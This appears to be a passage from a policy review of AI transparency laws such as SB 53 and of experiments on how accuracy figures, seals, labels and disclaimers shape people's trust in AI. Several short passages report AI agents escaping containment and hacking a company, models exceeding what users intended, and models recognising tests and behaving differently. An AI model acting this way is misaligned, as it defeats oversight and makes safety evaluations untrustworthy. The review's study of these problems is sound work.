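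Neither law gives ordinary deployers and users much information they can use directly. The risk results that SB 53 requires concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They don't include, for example, the error rate of a hospital's triage program. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, notes that companies that only buy or use AI tools have no direct duties under SB 53 but can use the disclosures to assess suppliers. The information that the EU requires developers to give companies building on their models is closer to what a deployer needs, but developers don't have to show it to anyone else.

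The computing threshold that defines a covered model could also become a problem, because a developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing could fall below it and not have to publish a report.

### The first year of SB 53

In the first year of SB 53, California's AI safety law, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one was a mistake.

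*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that misbehaved without anyone telling them to, notes that SB 53 counts a model's deception as a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nearly every incident in the study appears to fall outside the law's definitions, though the study leaves the final judgement to lawyers. Developers must report qualifying incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but these deadlines achieve little if few incidents qualify.

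Supporters judge SB 53 by a different standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy, with companies disclosing their practices and governments checking them. On this view, the disclosures are mainly for officials, so the law would not have failed if buyers ignored them. The report still recommends that California ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

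Other governments are divided between publication and private review. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California has also adopted standards for independent audits, which the governor's office calls the first in the nation. The federal government has moved towards secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes an executive order under which officials assess models' hacking abilities with classified tests, so a bank choosing a model could not read the results even if they would change its decision.

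### Why developers withhold results

Developers' most serious reason for withholding results is that some could help people do harm. If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, publishing the prompt would spread the method. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish a model's abilities, limitations and risk classification while taking care to limit such hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years (JD Supra, *California SB 53*).

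Developers withhold more than security concerns justify. A company can publish how often its safeguards fail without publishing the prompts that defeat them. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cited security when they withheld some information, yet both companies, like six others, described how they protect their models from theft. Developers also have no security reason to omit the temperature setting used on a mathematics test.

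Other omissions have commercial causes. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that companies may keep their computing spending secret from competitors. These concerns have little to do with safety evaluations, but the fear of being sued over published risks is relevant to them.

One compromise is to give sensitive details to a smaller audience. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that a company uses but has not released, suggests that developers share fuller reports privately with regulators or independent evaluators such as METR. These reports could make systems safer if the recipients can demand changes, but they can't help a user decide when to trust an answer. Partnership on AI warns that they can't replace public information as AI companies share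 more privately.

### Signalling or information?

Some of this record fits the view that publication mainly serves the publisher's reputation. Companies report abilities more often than risks, and safeguards more often than tests of those safeguards. Until the law changed, they could release a model first and publish its card later, when much of the attention had passed. When each company uses its own tests, every company can also present itself as a leader. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the worry that companies publish safety measures that appear to improve safety but don't, a practice critics call "safetywashing".

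Missing information alone is weak evidence for this view, since hobbyists and independent evaluators also leave out a lot. It is stronger evidence when a company publishes more about its models' abilities than about their risks, because laziness should affect both. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the difference, though buyers are equally uninformed whatever the motive.

Developers also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to exceed what users intended. Anthropic has reported that its models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and acknowledged that this weakens confidence in its results. A developer that never looked for such problems couldn't describe them in detail, so a specific admission of failure is harder to imitate than a high score. Publishing these findings is also risky, because a buyer comparing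 two system cards may choose the developer that looked less carefully.

Even frank reports can leave out how often a behaviour happened, which is what a deployer most needs to know. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two incidents the company reported.

The record fits selective disclosure better than either pure signalling or full information. Developers publish real and sometimes embarrassing findings, but they mostly choose the subject, the test and the date. A stricter check would compare developers' scores with outsiders' scores on every benchmark that both had run on the same model. If developers were careless, their scores should be too low about as often as too high, whereas if they were managing their reputations, most of the errors should be in their favour.

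## Experiments that show people accuracy figures and known limits

Even a complete and honest test result helps only if people respond to it sensibly. To study this, researchers give participants an accuracy figure for a whole system, let them use the system, and record whether they follow its advice. These experiments are the closest laboratory match to a published evaluation, though participants are much more likely to notice the figure than real users, who often miss it.

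### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied 1,994 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about the two people, guessed whether one wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that its predictions had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in how often the groups followed the model came from the stated figure.

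Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60% or 70% or saw no figure. When a participant's first guess differed from the model's, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, participants learned how many dates they had predicted correctly and that the model had got 80% right. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation, and people who had read 70% no longer differed significantly from those who had read 90% or 95%. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model.

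In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. It still had an effect after participants had seen the model get everything right, but had no significant effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap by using 50% and 90%, and the stated accuracy still had some effect after participants had seen the model get 55% right.

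A good statistician would keep trusting a published accuracy figure after a small shortfall but not after a large one. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 answers right about 13% of the time, so a user who sees it get 16 right has little reason to reject the published figure. It will get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20, so a user who sees that should conclude that the published test did not resemble the present task.

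The feedback also showed participants how accurate they were themselves. In all ten groups of the first experiment, they agreed with the model more after the feedback than before, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 3.4% of them had predicted the first 20 dates as well as the model. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's record with their own, and suggest asking users to try a task themselves before they use a model for it. A published evaluation gives users only the model's record. Because nearly everyone did worse than the model, most participants would have gained by following it more, and those who read the 60% figure probably got fewer answers right because of it.

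*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) extended this design by adding the model's confidence in each prediction. This line of research suggests that the accuracy people observe often outweighs both stated accuracy and confidence, according to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026).

People learn slowly from what they observe. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant, whose accuracy varied by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Participants revised their beliefs about the assistant in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, requires. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A person who rated the assistant ten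 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating three or four points higher. A strong published coding score may therefore raise expectations of the same model's medical advice, even if the system card gives a much lower score for medicine.

### When a figure corrects an expectation

An accuracy figure can also have no effect because it matches what people already believed. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 Americans transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was genuine in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI adviser's choices and could switch. The adviser was right on one, two or three of the five, and about half of the participants learned how many it got right.

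Participants who didn't know the accuracy of the least accurate adviser got fewer answers right with its help than they had alone. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. Disclosure also reduced reliance on the moderately accurate adviser. The most accurate adviser improved participants' answers by about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy.

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a person follows the adviser if they expect it to be right more often than they would be alone. Suppose someone would be right 40% of the time alone and expects the adviser to be right 60% of the time. They should stop following it if they learn that the true figure is 20%, but keep following it if the figure is 55%, even though they had overestimated it. A published figure therefore changes behaviour only if it moves the person's estimate of the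 adviser's accuracy past their own accuracy. A researcher who tested disclosure only on good systems could find no effect and miss its value as protection against bad ones.

Most of the unwarranted reliance in this experiment came from people who expected too much of the AI, but people can also expect too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), the AI was right 80% of the time, but participants estimated its accuracy at about 58%. They expected to get about 65% of answers right with its advice, and they got 64%. They would have done better by copying the AI's answers, so an accurate figure could have helped them if they had believed it.

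The accuracy figure in the lie-detection experiment was unusually informative because it described the same five answers that participants were about to see. A published benchmark describes past answers to other questions, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy on the user's own questions.

### A market that contains bad systems

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online for a simulated market in which each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin mark was cancerous, ten about loan applications and ten about whether hotel reviews were fake. In each round, participants could answer alone or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right, and ten new systems replaced the previous ones.

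Good systems were right 90% of the time. Bad systems, called "lemons", were right only 15% of the time (one passage of the paper gives 15% as their error rate, but the payoff calculations require 15% accuracy). Two-thirds of the lemons had a measured accuracy of about 65%, and the rest scored about 90%, like the good systems. The lemons scored higher in tests than in real use because they had learned from poor data.

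Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw their measured accuracy (partial disclosure). A smaller group of 30 people, all in the market with nine lemons, saw both accuracy and data quality (full disclosure), which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, which would earn them an average of 16.5 coins per decision. Delegating to a good system would earn an average of 27 coins, and delegating to a lemon would earn 4.5. The table shows the expected gain or loss from delegating one decision, calculated from these numbers.

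| Lemons among the ten systems | Systems labelled 90% | Delegating to a random system | Delegating to a system labelled 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 good, 1 lemon | +3.75 coins | +7.69 coins |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 lemons | −3.00 coins | +3.00 coins |
| 9 | 1 good, 3 lemons | −9.75 coins | −6.38 coins |

The paper gives somewhat different amounts for the markets with three and nine lemons, but with the same signs. A participant who used Bayes' rule and wanted only to earn the most coins would always delegate with three lemons. With six, they would delegate only if they could see the accuracy labels. With nine, they would not delegate even with the labels, because three of the four systems labelled 90% were lemons. Full disclosure makes delegation worthwhile again, gaining them 10.5 coins per decision.

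Participants did not come close to following these all-or-nothing strategies. Across the conditions with and without labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected these errors.

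Accuracy labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated in any of the markets, but they did affect which systems people chose. The labels cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 90% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. Over ten decisions, participants who saw labels earned 36 more coins in the three-lemon market and 24 more in the six-lemon market, equivalent to about 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers. The gain of eight coins in the nine-lemon market was not statistically significant.

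Partial disclosure thus helped participants choose between AI systems but did not change how much they relied on AI. Labels did not lead people who performed worse than the available systems to delegate more, or people who performed better to delegate less. Measuring only the delegation rate would have missed the clearly better choices that participants made in two of the three markets.

The third market is also an example of selective disclosure, since every accuracy figure in it was true but most of the systems with impressive figures were bad.

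Under full disclosure, participants delegated 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned an average of 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated everything, equivalent to about five correct answers out of thirty. They still delegated far more than the 33% in the same market without full disclosure, and earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only names. The information changed which system people chose and how much they relied on it, but they still relied on it much too little.

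Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Effort may also have mattered, because participants had to move the mouse over the systems to find the good one, and the systems changed every round. Each correct answer paid about ten pence, so delegating raised a typical person's expected earnings by only 3.5 pence. Some people may have preferred to look at the picture and guess. Only 30 people were in this condition, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

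### Telling people about a system's limits

A system card may also describe when a system fails, which an accuracy figure leaves out. Ventura and colleagues tested such a description on 418 people in the United Kingdom, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex and region. Each participant judged 15 of an AI system's predictions of whether a skin mark was melanoma. For each one, they saw the picture, a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that had most influenced it.

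Participants received one of five introductions. One gave no example predictions, one gave examples of confident predictions, one gave examples of unconfident predictions, and one gave an example of each. The fifth also gave both kinds of example, and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same skin mark could greatly change the prediction. Participants then used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy won a £1.50 bonus.

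Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and several measures of the system's actual performance. They report that only the disclosure of limits reliably affected calibration, and that it did so only for the case-by-case ratings, not for a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The difference from the group that saw no examples was statistically significant on three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy.

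Disclosing the limits raised average trust to about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group without examples, and raised estimates of accuracy by a similar amount. This is surprising, because people in the disclosure group had just seen that a brighter photograph can change the diagnosis. Perhaps frankness made the system seem more trustworthy, or the longer introduction made people feel that they understood it. If system cards have the same effect, an honest list of weaknesses could improve a product's reputation without making its users more careful.

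The results don't establish that the higher trust was better calibrated, as it could be if people had trusted the system too little before. The paper reports that the gap between trust and the performance measures differed between groups, but its main text doesn't say whether the gap shrank. Average trust in each of the five groups was also statistically indistinguishable from the share of correct predictions participants had seen, so there was no clear error for the disclosure to correct.

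It is also uncertain whether the description of limits caused the rise, because the group that learned about limits also saw two example predictions, while the comparison group saw none. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the altered pictures, and that difference was not significant. The description may still have had an effect too small for a study of this size to detect.

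The cases people saw appeared to matter much more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets of 15 and gave each participant one set. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust case by case, and the introduction added about 3%.

Much of this difference may come from how the study measures calibration. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. If the AI is right 70% of the time in one set of cases and 50% in another, people who see the first set will look perfectly calibrated and people who see the second will be 20 points off, even though nobody has noticed how accurate the AI is. The ratings themselves are a better test of whether people noticed the difference in accuracy. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction added nearly as much,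 5.4%.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants in the speed-dating experiment learned the model's overall score halfway through, but participants in this one never learned how many of the predictions they saw were right. They could compare the system's scores and maps with the picture, but most lacked the medical knowledge to judge them. Patients using a skin-checking app at home may be in the same position for months, so they could have less to learn from than users of a coding assistant, who can see when a program fails to run.

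These measures are all self-reports, and nobody in the study had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so a six-point rise in trust may not have changed what anyone would do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured both stated trust and actual reliance in 300 people who predicted which university students would drop out, with help from an AI. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Stated trust and actual reliance were only weakly correlated.

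### From an accuracy label to a system card

Most of these participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks, and professionals might use the same information better. Erlei and colleagues describe two studies of doctors. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to revise their judgements when it was uncertain. In Reverberi and colleagues' study, endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement much as Bayes' rule would recommend. Both groups received advice about individual cases from expert systems of verified quality. This is some evidence that trained people can use a reliable signal well, but a hospital reading a vendor's published results must first work out whether it has one.

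These experiments also gave participants far simpler information than a real safety evaluation contains. Participants saw one or two numbers, or a short demonstration of a weakness, and no experiment gave them the text of a real system card. A developer's finding that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions is hard to express as a percentage. To use it, a reader must work out which tasks it affects and what precaution would help.

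To make sure that people paid attention, Yin and colleagues repeated the stated accuracy beside every prediction, and Erlei and colleagues admitted only people who answered every question about the instructions correctly. For real products, Erlei and colleagues recommend putting such information next to the decision instead of in a separate document.

The largest possible bonus in the speed-dating experiment was four dollars, and Yin and colleagues caution against applying their results to doctors making life-or-death decisions. Higher stakes could make people read more carefully, and could also make them less willing to give up control.

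In the simulated market, each participant chose a system for one decision and then chose again. A hospital may choose one system for hundreds of staff and keep it for years, so better selection could matter more there. But staff who read a bad result can't switch systems. They can only ignore the system's advice or check it. Participants in the market couldn't check an answer before accepting it, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure improves oversight.

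Every participant with money at stake earned it by being right, so choosing a bad system reduced only that participant's earnings. To test whether people also act on results about harm to others, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack, researchers would have to let participants choose a system that benefits them but harms someone else.

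## Experiments with labels, seals and audit claims

Most people who buy a smart speaker will never look up its error rate or read a system card, but they may notice a label or seal on the box. A seal shows only that a product passed, while a graded label can also show that it did badly. Researchers have tested both, but mostly on imaginary products, so they have learned much more about trust than about reliance.

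### Ratings before and after a Swiss seal

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used a real seal, the Digital Trust Label of the nonprofit Swiss Digital Initiative. Companies that want the seal request an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Those that pass keep it for three years, and auditors check them twice in that time.

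The survey had 302 Swiss respondents, who matched the population by age and gender. Each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. For each use, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the seal, answered questions about it, and rated the same two uses again as if the AI had earned the seal.

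| | Before | After | Rise | Rise as a share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 16% |

The seal closed about the same share of the remaining distance to the top of the scale in every case (last column). Scharowski and colleagues conclude that it had more effect when the stakes were high, but the low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise. Respondents did say they wanted seals more for high-stakes uses, by 63% to 22%, but this measures their preference for seals rather than how strongly they reacted to one.

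The design may also have inflated the rise. Just before the second round of ratings, respondents had to say whether a seal would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Those who said yes may then have felt inconsistent repeating their earlier ratings. The study had no control group that rated everything twice without hearing about a seal, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the procedure. The Swiss Digital Initiative contributed 2,500 francs towards recruiting the respondents, though independent researchers designed and ran the study.

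### Who issues the seal

A later experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, though trust did rise if participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. The study registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award such a seal, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. An online experiment in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024) similarly suggests that consumers approve more of nonprofit certifiers than of commercial ones.

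If participants disagree about whether to trust a seal's issuer, the average could hide the seal's effect. Suppose half of them trust the issuer and raise their ratings by eight points, while the other half suspect a marketing trick and lower theirs by four. The average rises by only two points, which a small experiment could easily miss. The Swiss respondents, by contrast, rated a seal from a nonprofit foundation, which is close to the kind of issuer many of them preferred.

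*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) compared separate groups and still found that a seal raised trust, so the before-and-after design can't fully explain the conflict. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with a fictional AI system called MyJob. Some saw a simple seal for "trustworthy AI" and some saw none. The second experiment added a detailed seal that listed seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The third used the detailed seal and also included low-stakes systems that recommend music and television series. Participants rated the system's competence and their intention to use it on seven-point scales.

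| Experiment | People | Seal | Rise in perceived competence | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| Second | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| Third | 846 | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The effects were all in the same direction but varied greatly in size. The first two experiments recruited participants through social media and personal messages, and most of them lived in Germany. The third used a sample that approximated the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, so its estimates deserve the most weight. In that experiment, the detailed seal had less than a third of the effect it had in the second. The stakes made no significant difference, which is consistent with the last column of the Swiss results.

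The description of the issuer may explain why these experiments found an effect when Wischnewski and colleagues generally did not. Participants in the third experiment read that the seal came from a "foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness" and that a panel of experts had checked the product. They had no history with this unnamed foundation, and so no reason to distrust it. A real issuer has critics and may depend on fees from the companies it certifies.

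In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida and colleagues measured participants' intentions to adopt AI, not actual adoption, although they write in the subtitle that labels "increase adoption". The intentions are also hard to interpret in the hiring example, because job applicants rarely choose the system that screens them.

### When a competitor has a seal

The third experiment also tested whether one product's seal harms another product. Each participant rated two systems. In one group only the first system had a seal, and in the other group neither did. De Almeida and colleagues told all participants that such seals existed and pointed out when a system lacked one.

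People rated the competence of a system without a seal at 3.92 if the other system had a seal and 4.21 if it did not. Their intention to use the system without a seal also fell, from 3.32 to 3.03, if the other system had one. The lower ratings could reflect a sensible inference, since a seal on one system suggests that seals are obtainable and makes the lack of one on the other more suspicious.

Unraveling depends on this kind of suspicion, but a fall of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is unlikely to force many companies to seek an audit. The effect could be even smaller in a shop, where nobody points out that a product lacks a seal. The paper also does not make clear whether everyone rated the sealed system first. If half of the participants rated it second, they judged the unsealed system without a sealed one to compare it with, and the fall needs a different explanation.

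If the effect is real, some companies, such as a small developer with a good product but no money for an audit, will lose trust for reasons unrelated to safety. De Almeida and colleagues warn that this harm would be worse if certification were slow or biased.

### Graded labels

Scharowski and colleagues point out that when a seal is given only to products that pass an audit, a customer can't tell whether a product without the seal failed or was never audited. Graded labels avoid this problem when every product carries one.

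*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a label that looks like a horizontal traffic light. One hundred German speakers in Germany and Austria judged invented smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. A red, yellow or green light indicated how well the product met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, and some products had no label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use increased from red to yellow to green. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a better label, but the labels did not affect their opinion of its brand.

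Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with a yellow one. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) had found the same with 102 people and a label that covered only privacy and data security. People apparently assume that an unlabeled product is average, so a red label can lower their trust and a green one can raise it.

Suppose three products deserve trust of 30, 50 and 70 out of 100, and people who know nothing about them trust each at 50. The two better products qualify for a seal. People who see the seal know only that a product passed, so they trust each of the two at 60, the average of what they deserve. The seal therefore improves calibration for the best product but worsens it for the middle one, which people had already trusted at the right level.

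| Trust deserved | No label | Accurate graded label | Seal, if people ignore its absence | Seal, if people treat its absence as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Average error | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

If people ignore a missing seal, the seal raises average trust without making it more accurate. It corrects part of the error on the best product but creates an equal error on the middle one, and the worst product remains just as overrated. A stricter seal that only the best product could earn would cut the average error to 6.7, but people would still overrate the worst one. De Almeida and colleagues found a small penalty for unlabelled systems, which suggests that real buyers fall between the last two columns, probably closer to the one where people ignore a missing seal.

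Graded labels have this advantage only if bad products have to display them. No company would choose to put a red rating on its own fridge. Buyers who assume that an unlabelled product is average would not penalize the company for leaving the label off, just as diners in Los Angeles did not penalize restaurants for leaving off hygiene cards while the cards were voluntary.

One colour for seven criteria also hides which ones a product did badly on. A voice assistant might get a yellow light because it protects data well but often misunderstands people, or the reverse. A parent worried about recordings and a blind user who depends on accurate answers would need to know which.

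People who said they knew more about AI responded more strongly to Pfeuffer's labels, trusting products with green labels more and those with red labels less. People who said they knew less also responded, but their ratings changed by a smaller amount.

### A figure at the moment of choice

Rating products is easier than choosing between them, because a person can give every product with a seal a high rating without giving anything up. In a 2026 experiment, 365 participants chose between AI models, and seeing a comparison of the models' energy use at the moment of choice strongly affected which one they selected.

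Energy information is probably easier to act on than safety information. Almost everyone agrees that using less energy is better, and it can be measured in the same unit for every model. A reader who sees a safety score of 97% still has to work out whether the other 3% were rude answers or instructions for making a weapon, and whether the test resembled their own planned use. The score for a competing model may come from a different test.

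Choosing a model to save energy also has a more certain benefit than choosing one for safety. Using a small model to write a birthday message saves a little energy every time, and the user may not notice any difference in the message. A user who chooses a safer model may have to put up with more refusals, and the harm it guards against may be one they would never have encountered.

Much of the harm from energy use falls on other people, so the experiment is some evidence that people will act on information about harm to others. It doesn't show that they would do so if it meant giving up much themselves. A comparable experiment on AI safety would run the same test on several models and show the scores in the menu where people choose a model. It would also need to record whether people still chose the safer model when it was slower or refused more requests.

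### Trust without quality

Critics worry that a seal raises trust regardless of what it certifies. The Swiss survey partly supports this concern. Respondents put more trust in an AI for medical diagnosis after learning that it had the Digital Trust Label, but the label doesn't measure how often the AI's diagnoses are right. Its "reliability" criteria include uninterrupted service, which a hospital would want, but a patient might take "reliability" to mean accuracy.

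One of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted a criterion showing that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and others warned that a label without such figures could encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that the definition of "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected. In the survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI that had the label, but just 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI.

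Pfeuffer's experiment gives the critics stronger support. She assigned the label colours at random, without assessing the products, and didn't tell participants what a product had to do to earn green instead of yellow. Their trust still followed the colours. Advertising slogans on the same products had no effect on trust, even when there was no label. People seem to discount a seller's claims about itself but not a label, so a company with a weak product has more to gain from a lax certifier than from a better slogan.

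In 2014 TRUSTe, an American company that issued privacy seals to websites, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers, partly by skipping yearly checks it had promised to make. Scharowski and colleagues describe a similar problem with the CE mark, which companies sometimes put on products that don't meet European standards. Other organisations responded by introducing extra seals, which left consumers more confused.

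These examples show that people can trust a seal that doesn't deserve their trust. To test whether such a seal also leads people to follow bad advice, researchers have to vary the seal and the quality of the system separately and let people use the system. Most of the label experiments involved no working system.

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of a study of the same name, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Some used a certified system and others an uncertified one, and the systems also differed in reliability. Before using the AI, people with a certified system trusted it more than people with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. When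 a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, and this lowered their trust.

As in the speed-dating experiment, people's own experience of the system mattered more than what they had read about it. A false seal may therefore do limited damage where users quickly find out how good a system is, but it could do much more where they don't, as with a job applicant who never learns why the system rejected them. Procurement is also vulnerable, because a hospital often signs a contract before its staff have used the product much.

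The effect on reliance is harder to interpret. According to OwnYourAI, certification led people with an unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often, which the summary describes as more appropriate reliance. The summary doesn't report how often they followed wrong advice, so certification may have made them better at judging the system's answers or only more willing to accept them, right or wrong.

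## Experiments with warnings and uncertainty displays

People usually see a label before they start using a product. Developers can also put a cue beside each answer, where users see it while deciding whether to follow the advice. The cue can be a fixed disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", or an uncertainty display that changes with each answer, such as 90% confidence beside one and 40% beside the next.

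A cue can help a user decide which answers to doubt only if it varies from answer to answer. Take again a system that answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If a disclaimer makes a user reject 20 answers at random, 16 of those will on average be right, and the user will make 68 correct decisions instead of the 80 that come from following every answer. If a display instead marks 20 answers as doubtful and 14 of those are wrong, a user who rejects only the marked answers will make 88 correct decisions.

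For this to work, the system's confidence must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are right. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the marks would be random and the user would be back at 68. The confidence shown must also vary between answers, since a system that is right 80% of the time could show "80%" beside every answer and still be calibrated.

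A disclaimer can still help indirectly, if it persuades users to check answers and they can recognise a mistake when they look.

### Fixed disclaimers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to have two plausible diagnoses. The students chose one, read advice under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other, and could then change their minds. Some also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

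The title is stronger than the result. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments. Kıyak and colleagues think the students already doubted ChatGPT so much that a warning could hardly make them trust it less. Because both diagnoses were plausible in every case, the trial can't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

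For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 Americans online. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars from photographs. After answering each question alone, they read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. One group saw the plain advice, another saw it with a sentence reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted in red or pink.

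The table gives the error rates for cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

| Task | Cue | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | None | 56% | 34% |
| LSAT | Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| LSAT | Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Jars | None | 61% | 20% |
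| Jars | Disclaimer | 53% | 26% |
| Jars | Highlighting | 58% | 20% |

On the LSAT questions, participants who saw the disclaimer made both kinds of error less often. They were 1.62 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, compared with 1.17 times for those who saw plain advice, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). They were also the only group to gain less confidence after following bad advice than after following good advice.

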